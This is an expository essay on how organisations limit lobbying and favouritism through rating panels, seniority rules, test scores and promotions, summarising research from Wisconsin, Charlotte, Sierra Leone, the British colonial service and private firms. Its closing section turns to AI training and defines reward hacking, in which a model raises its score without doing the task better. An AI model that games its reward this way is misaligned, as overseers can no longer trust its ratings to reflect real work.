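The employees counted 7s in blocks of random digits for four minutes a round. Each figure the raters saw was the number of correct blocks plus or minus a random error, typically of up to three blocks. Some groups had a single rater who saw one figure, and others had a single rater who saw three. In a third set of groups, three raters saw one figure each and discussed them by online chat for two and a half minutes before giving a joint rating. For the first five rounds the employees earned a fixed amount per correct block, and for the last five their pay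 depended on the rating.

| | One rater, one figure | Three raters, one figure each | One rater, three figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in ratings, rounds 6 to 10 (blocks) | 2.37 | 1.75 | 1.52 |
| Output per round, rounds 1 to 5 (blocks) | 8.51 | 7.53 | 7.47 |
| Output per round, rounds 6 to 10 (blocks) | 8.50 | 8.15 | 8.66 |

The panel rated more accurately than the lone rater who saw one figure (p = 0.013). Its ratings also rose more with performance, by 0.65 for each extra block in the figures the raters saw, compared with 0.47 for the lone rater. An extra block was therefore worth more to an employee rated by a panel, which in the model means a higher b.

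The effect on effort is less clear. Employees under the panel produced less than those under the single rater in rounds 6 to 10, but they had started out slower. After adjusting for this, Ockenfels and colleagues estimate that the panel raised output by 0.63 blocks a round, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the last two rounds was 1.06 blocks, still only weak evidence of an effect. The researchers suggest that employees needed time to learn that the panel's ratings were more reliable.

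A single rater with three figures did at least as well as the panel, and the gain in employees' output was clearer (1.20 blocks a round). The panel's advantage came from having more information, and the discussion seems to have added nothing. A firm might get the same benefit by giving each supervisor more evidence, such as ratings from several project leaders, without a meeting where supervisors can lobby.

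The experiment could not show how lobbying would affect a panel. The raters earned money only for accuracy, sat in a different room from the employees, and agreed in 269 of 270 rounds. Supervisors in companies know the people they rate and often gain from rating them highly. Ockenfels and colleagues expect such interests to complicate a panel's work, and suggest majority voting or excluding supervisors with a conflict of interest from the discussion. But the supervisor with the strongest interest in an employee's rating usually also knows the employee's work best.

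## Seniority rules and fixed pay schedules

Calibration committees, quotas and masked evaluators all leave someone to judge the employee, and so someone the employee can try to win over. Under a seniority rule, nobody judges the employee. Anyone can work out the outcome from the date the employee joined, which neither flattery nor extra work for the boss can change. The drawback is that the employer makes no use of what its managers know, even when a supervisor is certain that the newest clerk is the best one.

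In the earlier model, a seniority rule sets the incentive strength, b, to zero. The employee then does no lobbying and makes no effort for the sake of the reward, so the surplus is zero. The best discretionary scheme always does better in this model, with a surplus of 1/(2(1 + k)), where k is the ease of influence. That surplus is 0.25 when k is 1 and still 0.10 when k is 4.

But the firm gets that surplus only if it can set b at its best value. In general the surplus is b − (1 + k)b²/2, which turns negative once b exceeds 2/(1 + k), twice the best value. With k = 4, the best b is 0.2, and any b above 0.4 is worse than no incentive at all. A firm can easily make a bonus smaller, but it can do little to shrink the gap between keeping a job and losing it. Seniority rules should therefore be most useful for decisions like layoffs. The firm also loses less by using them where people would work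 reasonably hard anyway, a possibility the model leaves out.

### Pay steps, layoffs and promotions

Most American public school districts pay teachers from a grid called a "steps-and-lanes" schedule. The rows are years of experience and the columns are degrees, and two teachers in the same cell earn the same however much their pupils learn. Good teachers may therefore work less hard or leave for a job that pays them more. Teachers can also game the degree columns, though not the experience rows, by taking another degree even if it doesn't improve their teaching, much as the employees in Milgrom and Roberts's theory polish their credentials.

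The usual rule for layoffs is "last in, first out", under which the newest employees go first. Suppose a district has to lay off a tenth of its teachers, and their quality follows a bell curve and is unrelated to length of service. The rule would then leave average teacher quality unchanged. If principals could identify the worst tenth exactly, the average would rise by 0.20 standard deviations, and if their opinions had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, it would rise by 0.10. Favouritism lowers that correlation, but it would have to be severe before principals did worse than chance. In practice beginners are often weaker than experienced teachers, so the rule probably does a little better than chance too.

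Promotion by seniority gives the higher job to whoever has served longest, even if someone else would do it better. This matters little when one of two clerks doing the same work is made senior, but it matters a great deal when the job is running a hospital.

### Other reasons to reward long service

A firm may have a seniority rule for reasons other than preventing lobbying, and a common one is deferred pay. Suppose an employee produces 50 a year, and the firm pays 40 a year for the first ten years and 60 a year for the next ten. Ignoring interest, the employee earns the full value of the work over twenty years. But after ten years the firm is holding back 100, which the employee recovers only by staying. An employee fired for slacking would lose that money, so the rising wage encourages effort without any annual rating.

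The firm now has a reason to dismiss people in their tenth year and keep the 100. Laying off the newest employees first removes this temptation, so the pay steps and the layoff rule support each other. In *The Wage Premium for Job Seniority During the 1980s and Early 1990s*, Dave Marcotte raises the possibility that layoffs and changes in firm structure have made such contracts harder to honour.

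Seniority rules can also support training. Newcomers learn much of a job from experienced colleagues, who have little reason to teach well if the pupil might later take their place. A rule that always lays off newcomers first removes that risk. Loberg's employees, by contrast, shared fewer facts when a colleague's gain came at their expense.

Unions and the labour market also shaped seniority pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Falling wages and discretionary pay-setting practices* (2023), factory foremen largely set American wages informally before the 1910s. Employers then moved to standard rates, based mostly on job title and seniority, to reduce quitting. Unions encouraged the change because they saw it as fairer and as a way to reduce competition among workers. Foremen with that much power probably had favourites, so influence costs may also have contributed, but we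 can't infer this from the rule alone, because a firm trying to stop lobbying could have adopted the same pay scale as one trying to reduce quitting.

### Wisconsin's schools after the pay schedule

Cases where discretion replaced a rule are more informative. In 2011 the Wisconsin legislature unexpectedly passed Act 10, which ended the unions' power to negotiate teachers' salary schedules. Districts could now set pay as they liked and bargain with individual teachers. Biasi (2021) studied what followed in *The Labor Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*.

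Existing agreements stayed in force until they expired, and Biasi explains in Education Next's *Wisconsin’s Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* that the expiry dates differed between districts for effectively random reasons. She could therefore compare districts whose agreements had just expired with districts whose agreements were still in force. She also read the districts' 2015 employee handbooks and found that about half had replaced the seniority schedule with flexible pay.

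Biasi measured teachers by their value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores. Wisconsin's data link pupils to a grade but not to a classroom, so she had to infer each teacher's contribution from changes in results as teachers came and went. She checked this method on New York City records, which identify classrooms, and found it unbiased but less precise than the usual method.

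In the flexible districts, but not in the seniority districts, teachers with high value-added got larger raises than those with low value-added. None of the districts calculated value-added, so the administrators who set pay had evidently recognized many of the good teachers in some other way. A seniority schedule does not use that information.

Biasi's 2018 working paper of the same title illustrates the consequences with the salaries two neighbouring districts pay a teacher who has a master's degree and four years of experience.

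| | Appleton (flexible pay) | Oshkosh (seniority pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary range in 2010 | $46,500 to $49,000 | $42,000 to $49,000 |
| Salary range after the reform | $44,000 to $68,000 | $39,000 to $43,000 |
| Teachers arriving from the other district in the four years after the reform | 10 | 5 |
| Their value-added | All above the median | All below the median |

Only four teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the four years before the reform. The ten who moved afterwards gained an average of $6,500 a year, or 16%. Teachers who moved from Appleton to Oshkosh got no significant raise.

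The pattern held across the state, not only in these two districts. Teachers with high value-added were more likely than others to move from seniority districts to flexible ones, and 44% less likely to leave the market. The moves out of seniority districts are the loss of better workers that Lazear warned of.

Overall, value-added in the flexible districts rose by 0.11 standard deviations relative to the others, roughly enough to move an average teacher from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Biasi attributes about 40% of this gain to greater effort and 60% to changes in who taught there. Those changes came partly from other districts losing good teachers. When she simulated a state in which every district rewarded quality at the same rate, the workforce improved much less, because good teachers no longer had a reason to move. Her simulation left out any gains from extra effort, which would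 remain.

The districts chose whether to keep the schedule, which could bias the comparison. Act 10 also made employees pay more towards pensions and health care, and it weakened unions in all districts. Biasi found that the two groups of districts had followed similar trends before the reform, and calculated that unmeasured differences could explain at most 7% of the main effect.

Nobody observed lobbying in Wisconsin, and the nearest thing to it is individual bargaining, where a persuasive teacher may get more than an equally good colleague. According to an American Economic Association summary of Biasi's research, a pay gap appeared once teachers negotiated their own salaries, where none had existed under the schedule. The summary also cites a finding that attracting better teachers widened the disparities between more and less disadvantaged students. Biasi calls for some caution about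 using flexible pay without corrections.

Freedom to set pay also has no effect if managers don't use it. Biasi contrasts her results with Willén's study of Sweden, where public school teachers also started bargaining individually. Their pay did not begin to vary with teacher quality, and the change had no effect on who taught or how well pupils did.

### When American firms dropped standard rates

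American employers in the 1970s and 1980s seem to have used their discretion partly to pay less, whereas Wisconsin's administrators mostly used theirs to pay good teachers more. *Wage Stagnation and the Decline of Standardized Pay Rates, 1974–1991* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2023) uses an annual Department of Defense survey of how private employers paid blue-collar workers. It counts a job's pay as standardized if everyone in the job earned the same rate or if pay varied only with seniority. The share of jobs with standardized pay fell from about three quarters in 1974 to half in 1991, while merit pay and other flexible systems spread.

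The researchers followed 12,677 jobs through the switch. Real wages had been steady in the preceding years, which makes it unlikely that employers simply switched when wages were already falling. Wages fell by 0.7% in the year of the switch and were 1.3% lower three years later, according to estimates in the article's online appendix. The lowest-paid workers in each job lost the most. Where a union was present throughout, wages did not fall.

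MIT Sloan's *When Managerial Discretion about Compensation Brings Lower Pay* explains that the workers who earned less were probably new hires, whom employers could now start on lower pay without upsetting existing staff. The survey didn't record who the workers were, so the researchers inferred this because jobs tended to be growing when they switched to managerial discretion over pay.

The study measured wages and did not examine effort, retention or lobbying. Even so, its results give employees a reason, unrelated to their own lobbying, to want a fixed schedule. A schedule stops the firm from underrating good work to save money, the temptation that Gibbons described. Employers also had a reason to give schedules up. Massenkoff told the American Economic Association that the inflation of the period may have scared firms away from getting locked into much higher salaries.

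The result may also be weaker evidence about seniority than it first appears. In a *Replication study of Massenkoff & Wilmers, 2023*, Soulage (2024) reproduced the main estimates, then separated jobs with a single rate for everyone from jobs that pay by length of service. Most of the wage advantage came from the single-rate jobs. Wages in the length-of-service jobs were hardly higher than in jobs with flexible pay, and in some estimates slightly lower. The replication is short and no journal has vetted it, but the distinction is an obvious one to draw, and if the finding holds, much of the evidence would concern single-rate pay rather than seniority rules.

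### Layoffs in Charlotte

During the Great Recession, most teacher layoffs in the United States started with the newest teachers. Many union contracts and state laws require this, according to Education Next. North Carolina bans collective bargaining in the public sector, and the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district gave its principals a good deal of discretion when it cut staff in 2009 and 2010. *Teacher layoffs, teacher quality and student achievement* (Kraft, 2015) examines which teachers the principals chose to lay off.

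Principals still laid off mostly junior people; 84% of the teachers who lost their jobs were probationary, according to Education Week's (2015) report on the study. But principals also chose less effective teachers to lay off at every level of seniority, and pupils did better as a result. Kraft identified the effect on pupils by comparing grades within the same school, since one grade might lose a strong teacher and another a weak one. This controls for differences between schools, such as a better principal or richer parents.

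Discretion also reduced the number of people who lost their jobs. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ) reports Kraft's estimate that the district saved more than $30 million with 645 layoffs, or about $46,500 each. Under last in, first out, 781 layoffs would have saved $25 million, or about $32,000 each, because new teachers earn the least. At that rate the district would have needed more than 900 layoffs to save as much.

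Charlotte's layoff choices look less discretionary on closer inspection. Kraft found that administrators chose low performers and teachers without tenure, but also teachers who had come back from retirement, had been hired late, or lacked a full licence. These last three facts are on file, so a teacher couldn't have changed them by courting the principal, although that might have changed whether the principal acted on them. The district seems to have used several fairly sensible criteria, while others used a single crude one.

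The study measured who stayed and what pupils learned, but it gives no evidence of how much teachers lobbied. Because it covered a single episode, it also couldn't show what would happen if teachers expected principals to choose who stays in every future recession. With their jobs at stake, teachers would have good reason to start seeking their principals' favor early.

Seniority rules can prevent favouritism and still produce very uneven results, a drawback that neither the model nor Kraft's comparison includes. Kraft and Bleiberg (2021), in *The Inequitable Effects of Teacher Layoffs*, reviewed the research on the recession and concluded that layoffs by seniority fall disproportionately on teachers of color, who are more likely to be early in their careers.

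### Promotion in Sierra Leone's health service

There is much less evidence on promotion by seniority. The best recent experiment, *Promotions and Productivity* (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta, 2025), compared promotion at a boss's discretion with promotion on measured results and did not include a seniority rule. It is still useful here because it looked directly for lobbying, which few other studies have done.

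Researchers worked with Sierra Leone's Ministry of Health in 372 local health units. Each unit had one supervisor and about eight community health workers, who visit households. When the supervisor's post fell vacant, the head of the unit normally chose one of the workers, and only about half of the workers thought the best performer would get it. In a random half of the units, the ministry committed to choosing the new supervisor by the number and length of workers' visits, which the researchers measured through household surveys. Ten months later, workers in those units were making 22% more visits, and the visits were longer. Only nine posts had fallen vacant in that time, so the workers were responding to the prospect of promotion.

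The experiment also varied what workers knew about supervisors' pay. Supervisors earned 250,000 leones a month and workers 150,000, but only about a third of workers knew the supervisors' figure. The researchers told workers in a random half of the units what supervisors earned. Workers who had underestimated it learned that promotion was worth more than they had thought. They then made 23% more visits where promotion depended on measured results, although that estimate alone could be due to chance, and 27% fewer where the boss decided promotions. The evidence for a difference between the two responses is much stronger (p = 0.006), though the researchers had not planned in advance to split workers by their prior beliefs.

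The researchers found no sign that lobbying caused the fall under discretion, although a bigger prize gives workers more reason to lobby the boss. Workers were no more likely to have communicated with the head of the unit, and they spent no more time on activities that didn't involve patients. The researchers conclude that workers probably lost motivation because they found it unfair that a large reward didn't go to the most productive. The Indian factory workers reacted in much the same way to unexplained pay gaps.

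This study is weak evidence against lobbying elsewhere, because the workers lived in scattered villages and half had never spoken to the head of their unit, whereas township clerks in China saw their boss every day. But the study shows a drawback of discretion that the earlier model omits. In the model, a bigger reward always brings more effort, even if it also brings lobbying. Here, a bigger reward brought less effort.

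Deserranno and colleagues suggest that where an organization can't promote on merit, a seniority rule may work better than managerial discretion because it does less harm to morale. This is an inference, since none of the units they studied promoted by seniority. Under such a rule, workers would not see a well-connected colleague win the post, but the best of them would have no promotion incentive to make more visits.

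### Patronage in the British Empire

A British civil service reform offers a rare chance to compare the same organization with and without managerial discretion. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies appointed colonial governors at his own discretion. The Warren Fisher reform then put appointments under an independent board. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) used records from 1854 to 1966 to compare governors who were connected to the Secretary of State with those who were not.

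Xu's 2017 working paper covers 456 governors in 70 colonies. Xu counted a governor as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, belonged to the same group, such as the aristocracy, or had gone to the same elite school or university. Ministers lasted only about three years on average, so the same governor could be connected one year and unconnected the next. Xu could therefore compare each governor's connected and unconnected years, which deals with the possibility that well-born governors were more or less able than others.

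Before 1930, colonial governors earned 10% higher salaries when they were connected to the minister. Each post had a fixed salary, so the gain came from getting better colonies, which Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* describes as larger, closer to London and less deadly to settlers. In years when a governor was connected to the minister, he raised 4% less revenue than he did in the same colony in other years. Much of the shortfall came from tax exemptions for the settler elite. London wanted its governors to raise revenue, but revenue doesn't measure whether taxpayers were better off.

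Both gaps disappeared after 1930. The Depression and other changes in the empire came at about the same time, but they could explain this only if they affected connected and unconnected governors differently. Xu also estimates that each extra year under a connected governor before the reform lowered a country's ratio of tax to GDP in 2010 by 0.7 percentage points. That is a very large effect for a single year so long ago, and the estimate deserves less confidence than the comparisons within a governor's career.

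Xu's evidence covers both selection and effort, but he did not observe lobbying. He measured family and school ties, and a minister may have helped a relative who never asked for a favour. The Colonial Office got rid of the favouritism by changing who decided, and the new board still had to judge the candidates, whereas a seniority rule would have promoted whoever had served longest.

Reforms of this kind don't always take hold. Brufal (2026), in *The dynamics of institutional change*, studied thousands of people who entered the British civil service between 1864 and 1875, before and after an 1870 reform required many departments to hire by examination. Patronage declined in those departments but remained an important route into them. Departments with more routine work adopted the examinations and others did not, which Brufal attributes to whether a department thought examinations measured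 the skills the job required.

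## Formulas and test scores in place of managers' judgement

A seniority rule uses none of what managers know about who works well. A test score or a sales formula captures some of it, because it ranks people on something connected with the job. Employees also can't raise a sales figure by doing the boss personal favours. But a firm that decides by score alone still makes no use of things its managers know but the score omits, such as how a candidate handled an awkward question or which clerk the others go to for help.

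Managers also overrule scores for worse reasons. A recruiter who hires a low-scoring applicant may have spotted a talent that the test missed, or may just have liked someone with the same hobby. The two cases look the same at the time of hiring, so a firm can only tell them apart by how the hires turn out.

### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines whether recruiters overrule test scores only when they know better. If so, the recruiters who overrule scores most often should make the best hires. If their hires are worse, at least some of the overruling comes from bias or error.

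The evidence comes from the records of 15 firms that hire for the same low-skilled service job. The data supplier did not let the researchers name the job, but it resembles data entry, test grading or call-centre work, and each worker does a single task alone. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire on their skills, personality and fit for the job. An algorithm built from the answers and later performance of other workers graded 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the grade but left the hiring decision to them.

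Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This is a reasonable measure for these firms, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, and the share who lasted a year rose by 7.5 percentage points, so the recruiters' unaided judgement had evidently missed something.

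In the researchers' model, a recruiter prefers applicants with a high value of (1 − w)a + wp, where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm, p is how much the recruiter personally likes the applicant, and w, between 0 and 1, is the recruiter's bias. (These letters replace the paper's own, which would clash with the earlier model.) The recruiter knows p exactly but has only a rough impression of a. Recruiters make more exceptions to the test if their impressions are more accurate or their w is higher, so the quality of the hires can separate knowledge from bias but the number of exceptions can't.

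For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-graded applicant in the same pool who was not hired. They then divided the total by the highest number possible in that pool. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both reds and a yellow would have made 19, the most possible, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. Across nearly 3,700 real pools the average rate was 22%, and some of the 445 recruiters consistently made more exceptions than others.

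Among recruiters at the same location who chose from similar pools, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The test also lengthened stays less at locations that often overruled it. The estimated increase was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above that.

The researchers also compared workers hired as exceptions with the higher-scoring applicants they had displaced. Sometimes a recruiter passed over a green applicant for a yellow or red one, then hired the green applicant a month or more later. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red one. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison probably favours the test somewhat, because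 the green applicants whom recruiters later hired may have been better than those nobody ever hired.

Recruiters might have made exceptions to hire people who would do better work but leave sooner. The researchers could check this for about a quarter of the workers, at six of the firms, where they had data on output per hour. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, and the estimate, though imprecise, rules out all but a very small gain.

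### How a recruiter can know something and still do worse

The result shows that some exceptions come from bias or error, but not that recruiters know nothing or that the firms should stop them making exceptions. For example, suppose that greens stay 121 days on average and yellows 109 (invented figures, loosely based on the firms' averages), but a good interviewer can occasionally find a yellow who will stay 150.

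| Ten hires | Average stay (days) |
|---|---|
| Ten greens, no exceptions | 121.0 |
| Recruiter A: nine greens, one yellow found by good judgement | 123.9 |
| Recruiter B: six greens, one yellow found by good judgement, three yellows the recruiter liked | 120.3 |

Recruiter B makes more exceptions than recruiter A and gets worse hires, which matches the pattern in the data. B still had some useful knowledge, since one of B's four exceptions was an excellent choice. Banning exceptions would gain 0.7 days per hire with B but lose 2.9 with A.

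An exception based on real knowledge gains 29 days over hiring a green, and one made because the manager likes the applicant loses 12. Exceptions therefore lengthen the average stay if at least 29% of them are based on real knowledge. For reds, who stay about 91 days, the loss is 30 days, so the share has to be about half.

A firm could instead cap the number of exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work by Alex Frankel (2017) that finds conditions under which a cap is the best policy. In the example, a cap of one would raise B's average to 123.9 if B used the exception on the well-judged yellow, but lower it to 119.8 if B used it on a favourite. A cap therefore works best with recruiters who know which of their hunches are good. A firm could also restrict only the recruiters with poor records, tell recruiters how their hires turned out, or tie recruiters' pay to the results.

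The study's data have two weaknesses. The firms recorded hires but not job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Exception rates were also not randomly assigned, so some recruiters may have faced weaker green applicants than colleagues at the same location did, in ways the grades did not capture.

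The jobs are also unusually well suited to a test. The work is simple and nobody depends on a teammate. Recruiters generally do not supervise the people they hire, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes or to judge who would work well together. Applicants also had little time to win the recruiters' favour. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about bias and error than about lobbying, although an applicant's charm in an interview can have an effect similar to lobbying.

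Other research that Hoffman and colleagues cite is mixed. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that algorithms did better than judges at deciding which arrestees to detain before trial. Li and Agha (2015) found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals could recognize quality that did not show up in CVs or other numerical measures. Grant reviewers spend their working lives on the subject they judge, which may matter more than whether they are judging a person or a proposal.

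### Discretion over the weights

Many firms have plenty of performance measures but let supervisors decide how much each one counts. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied this arrangement over several years at a leading international retail bank, where supervisors used their judgement to set bonuses from a balanced scorecard, a list of financial and non-financial measures.

In a study summarized by James Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, supervisors at a bank used factors that were not on its scorecard, ignored measures that were, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

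Supervisors can favour someone under such a plan without altering any figures. Suppose one employee scores 90 on sales and 70 on customer satisfaction, and another scores 75 and 90. If sales count for 60% and satisfaction for 40%, the first employee wins by 82 to 81. If those weights are reversed, the second wins by 84 to 78. A supervisor who sets the weights after seeing the scores can give the bonus to either employee and defend the choice with accurate numbers. Employees who can't tell which measure will count most also have more reason to spend time finding out what the supervisor wants.

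The complaints do not prove favouritism, since people who receive small bonuses often suspect it. A better reason to doubt the supervisors' judgement is that, according to Martin, they gave more weight to financial measures than to the non-financial measures that best predicted the bank's later financial results. Among several types of measure, they also favoured those with a target attached. Supervisors with good private knowledge might instead be expected to use early signs that had not yet appeared in the accounts. But this was one bank, and a fixed formula with badly chosen weights would have had the same fault every year.

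Supervisors elsewhere seem to use their discretion to correct for formulas' flaws. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues studied 526 department managers in 250 car dealerships (*Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*). Dealerships relied more on subjective bonuses when they invested more in long-term intangibles and when their departments depended more on one another. In both situations, this year's figures are a poor measure of a manager's contribution. Subjective bonuses also protected managers when a formula would have cut their pay.

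### Giving supervisors the figures

A firm can also leave evaluation to the supervisor and supply better information. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, analysed an experiment that a German retail bank ran in 2003. Each branch earned a bonus pool if its profits passed a target, and the branch manager divided the pool among the employees. The managers had no access to individual sales records, so they relied on their impressions. Some kept notes, but this took a lot of time.

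The bank chose 23 of its more than 250 branches at random, after grouping them by size, profit and growth. From July, managers in those branches could see how much profit each employee had brought in, and the bank told them to set individual targets and divide the bonus accordingly. The other branches carried on as before.

The table shows how profits changed relative to the other branches. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

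| Product | All branches | Up to 6 employees | More than 6 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | +0.7% | −2.8%* | +1.6% |
| Investment products | +18%* | +28%* | +15%* |
| Savings plans | +42%* | +2% | +52%* |
| Credit cards | +10% | +3% | +11% |
| Total | +2.0%* | −0.5% | +2.6%* |

Total profits rose by only 2% because loans, which brought in more than 90% of profits, hardly changed. Much of the rise in savings plans came in October, when customers rushed to sign up before an expected cut in a government subsidy and the 23 branches that received the figures took more advantage of the rush than other branches did. The estimates are also imprecise because so few branches received the figures.

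Manthei and Sliwka explain the pattern by the supervisor's limited attention. In their model, a supervisor who sees an employee's work only briefly doesn't trust the impression much and gives a rating close to the average, which reduces the employee's reward for good work. If performance varies between employees as much as the error in a single observation does, a supervisor who has observed an employee t times gives those observations a weight of t/(t + 1). A supervisor with time for twelve observations can observe each of three employees four times, which gives a weight of 0.8, or each of twelve employees once, which gives a weight of 0.5. So even if the bank promises the same bonus in both branches, the incentive is 0.8 of the promised strength in the smaller branch and 0.5 in the larger one.

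A supervisor who is short of time also watches the most valuable work, which in the bank was loans, so employees could neglect other products without much risk. The new figures covered every product equally, which would explain why the smaller products gained most. It would also explain why total profit rose more than 5% in the largest fifth of branches and not at all in the smallest, although the figures may also have reduced free-riding in large teams or freed managers' time for selling.

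In the small branches, every employee sold all the products, so selling investment products left less time for selling loans, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory would predict. Employees in larger branches tended to specialize, and loan sales there did not fall.

Employees responded to the measure before it took effect. Managers learned of the change two months ahead, and the number of appointments employees arranged with customers immediately rose by about 11%, but profits did not rise until July. Manthei and Sliwka conclude that employees met customers early and delayed the sales until the bank was counting them. The delay cost the bank little, but H.J. Heinz's managers shifted shipments between years for the same reason.

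The study shows that better information raised profits, but the data do not include individual bonuses, so it is unclear how much discretion the managers gave up. They may have followed the figures exactly, which would make this a test of a formula, or used them alongside their own impressions. The bank was satisfied enough to extend the system to all its branches.

### Skill or leniency

A firm without such figures has to interpret the differences between its supervisors' ratings. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2020), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service firm varied widely in how they rated employees of similar quality. They considered two explanations. Some supervisors may be more lenient, so their employees gain pay without doing anything extra. Or some may be better managers, so the same person does better work for them and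 deserves the higher rating.

It isn't possible to tell which it is from the ratings alone. Knowing an employee's quality before they joined the team isn't enough either, because a good manager improves people after they arrive.

CCP's *Supervisors and performance systems* (2017), a short brief on the research, says that supervisors' grading habits plausibly reflect differences in productivity. It advises caution about forced curves, which would limit how the better supervisors can use ratings, and suggests that firms train supervisors to rate fairly instead.

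This differs from the recruiters' results, since the supervisors who departed from the norm seem to have had good reason, while the recruiters who did so got worse results. The settings may explain the difference. The supervisors saw their employees at work and had to go on managing them, while the recruiters met applicants briefly and had little to do with them afterwards. Hoffman, Kahn and Li cite the Scandinavian research as evidence that discretion can be valuable in skilled work. Kahn worked on both studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival schools of thought.

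Better management is only a plausible explanation for generous ratings, though, and leniency can also be present at the same firm. A particular supervisor who gives generous ratings may be lenient even if such supervisors are better managers on average. A firm that stopped checking ratings because of this finding would make leniency easier.

### Promotion as a remedy

Discretion does the least harm when the person deciding bears the consequences of a bad decision. Fairburn and Malcomson (2001), in *Performance, Promotion, and the Peter Principle*, use this to explain why firms reward people with promotions, even though a bonus could reward good work without moving anyone into a job that may not suit them. Their theory concerns work that outsiders cannot verify, so a manager could get away with rewarding whoever curried favour.

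Suppose a manager can give a bonus of 1,000 to one of two employees. The money is the firm's, so the manager loses nothing by choosing the wrong one, and a small favour can change the decision. Now suppose the prize is a job as the manager's deputy, and a weak deputy would cost the manager 500 a year in lost bonus for five years. The weaker employee would have to offer the manager something worth more than 2,500 to get the job. In the earlier model, using a promotion as the prize lowers k, the ease of influence, without a written rule.

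Fairburn and Malcomson also argue that this need not put people in the wrong jobs if employees don't mind risk. If they do, the firm may, for example, promote more people than is efficient.

The argument depends on the manager staying to work with whoever is promoted. A manager who expects to move on soon, like those who rotated between teams at the firm that Cullen and Perez-Truglia studied, has less reason to care who becomes deputy. British colonial ministers, who lasted about three years on average, had even less reason. The remedy also doesn't help employees with no prospect of promotion, and it fails if the manager would rather have a loyal deputy than an able one.

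Some firms keep managers' preferences out of promotion decisions by promoting whoever has the best figures. Benson, Li and Shue studied the drawbacks of this practice among sales workers at 214 American firms. They tested the Peter Principle, a half-serious claim from 1969 that firms promote competent people until they reach a job they can't do.

Sales figures weighed heavily in promotions. Naked Capitalism's *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), a column by the researchers themselves, reports that someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But the best sellers made worse managers. According to NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), subordinates' sales tended to fall when their new manager had been an outstanding seller.

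Part of this pattern could arise even if selling ability did no harm to management. A firm that promotes a mediocre seller probably saw some other strength, such as a talent for coaching, whereas a star could be promoted on sales alone. This selection would by itself link high sales to weaker management among promoted people. According to the researchers, quoted in Arnold Kling's *The Economics of the Peter Principle*, the pattern remained after they adjusted for who got promoted. Whoever picked the mediocre sellers also seems to have judged their other strengths well, which matters for the question of discretion.

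Benson and colleagues' estimates imply that firms could raise managers' performance by about 30% if they promoted on other criteria. Firms may still be right to promote good sellers, since the prospect of promotion motivates people to work, as it did for health workers in Sierra Leone when their visits counted towards promotion. Passing over the top seller can also look like favouritism. A firm could reward sales with money and fill management jobs on other grounds, but somebody would then have to judge who would manage well. Promoting on sales figures, like promoting on seniority, avoids arguments over that judgement but produces some worse managers.

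### When each side wins

A score should decide almost all hiring for jobs like the ones Hoffman and colleagues studied. Firms hire thousands of people for the same simple task, so they have plenty of past cases to build a score from, and a recruiter's impression of an applicant adds little. They probably still shouldn't ban all exceptions. They can let recruiters make some, and withdraw that freedom from those whose exceptions keep turning out badly.

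The case for judgement grows as the work becomes more varied and skilled, and as more of its value lies in what numbers don't measure. It is stronger still if the evaluator sees a lot of the employee's work and is affected by the decision, as a department head is when choosing a deputy, but a distant executive is not when dividing a bonus pool among people they rarely see.

The evaluator who knows an employee's work best is usually also the one the employee can most easily court, as the township clerks in China did. None of the research on hiring tests, bank branches or sales promotions recorded lobbying, so a firm that compares a score with a supervisor on accuracy alone will tend to overrate the supervisor. The firm can also overrate the score. Once people learn what a score rewards, they aim for it, so a score that worked well in a trial may get worse with use. For example, an applicant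 who knows which answers earn a green rating can give them.

A formula's value also depends on how much of the job it covers. The German bank's figure worked because it counted the profit on every product, and even then employees in small branches sold fewer loans. The car dealerships could not put the current year's investment in reputation into a formula, so they left it to supervisors' judgement. Where a firm can measure only part of a job, it may do better to give supervisors that measure as evidence than to base pay on it directly.

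Firms can check much of this in their own records if they keep the score, the manager's decision and the person's later performance. Most firms will know the outcome only for the people they chose, which is why applicants a recruiter first passed over and then hired were so useful to Hoffman and colleagues.

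## Counterparts of these rules in AI training

Developers of language models have tried versions of most of the rules that firms use, usually to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

### How ratings train a model

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely and the others less likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

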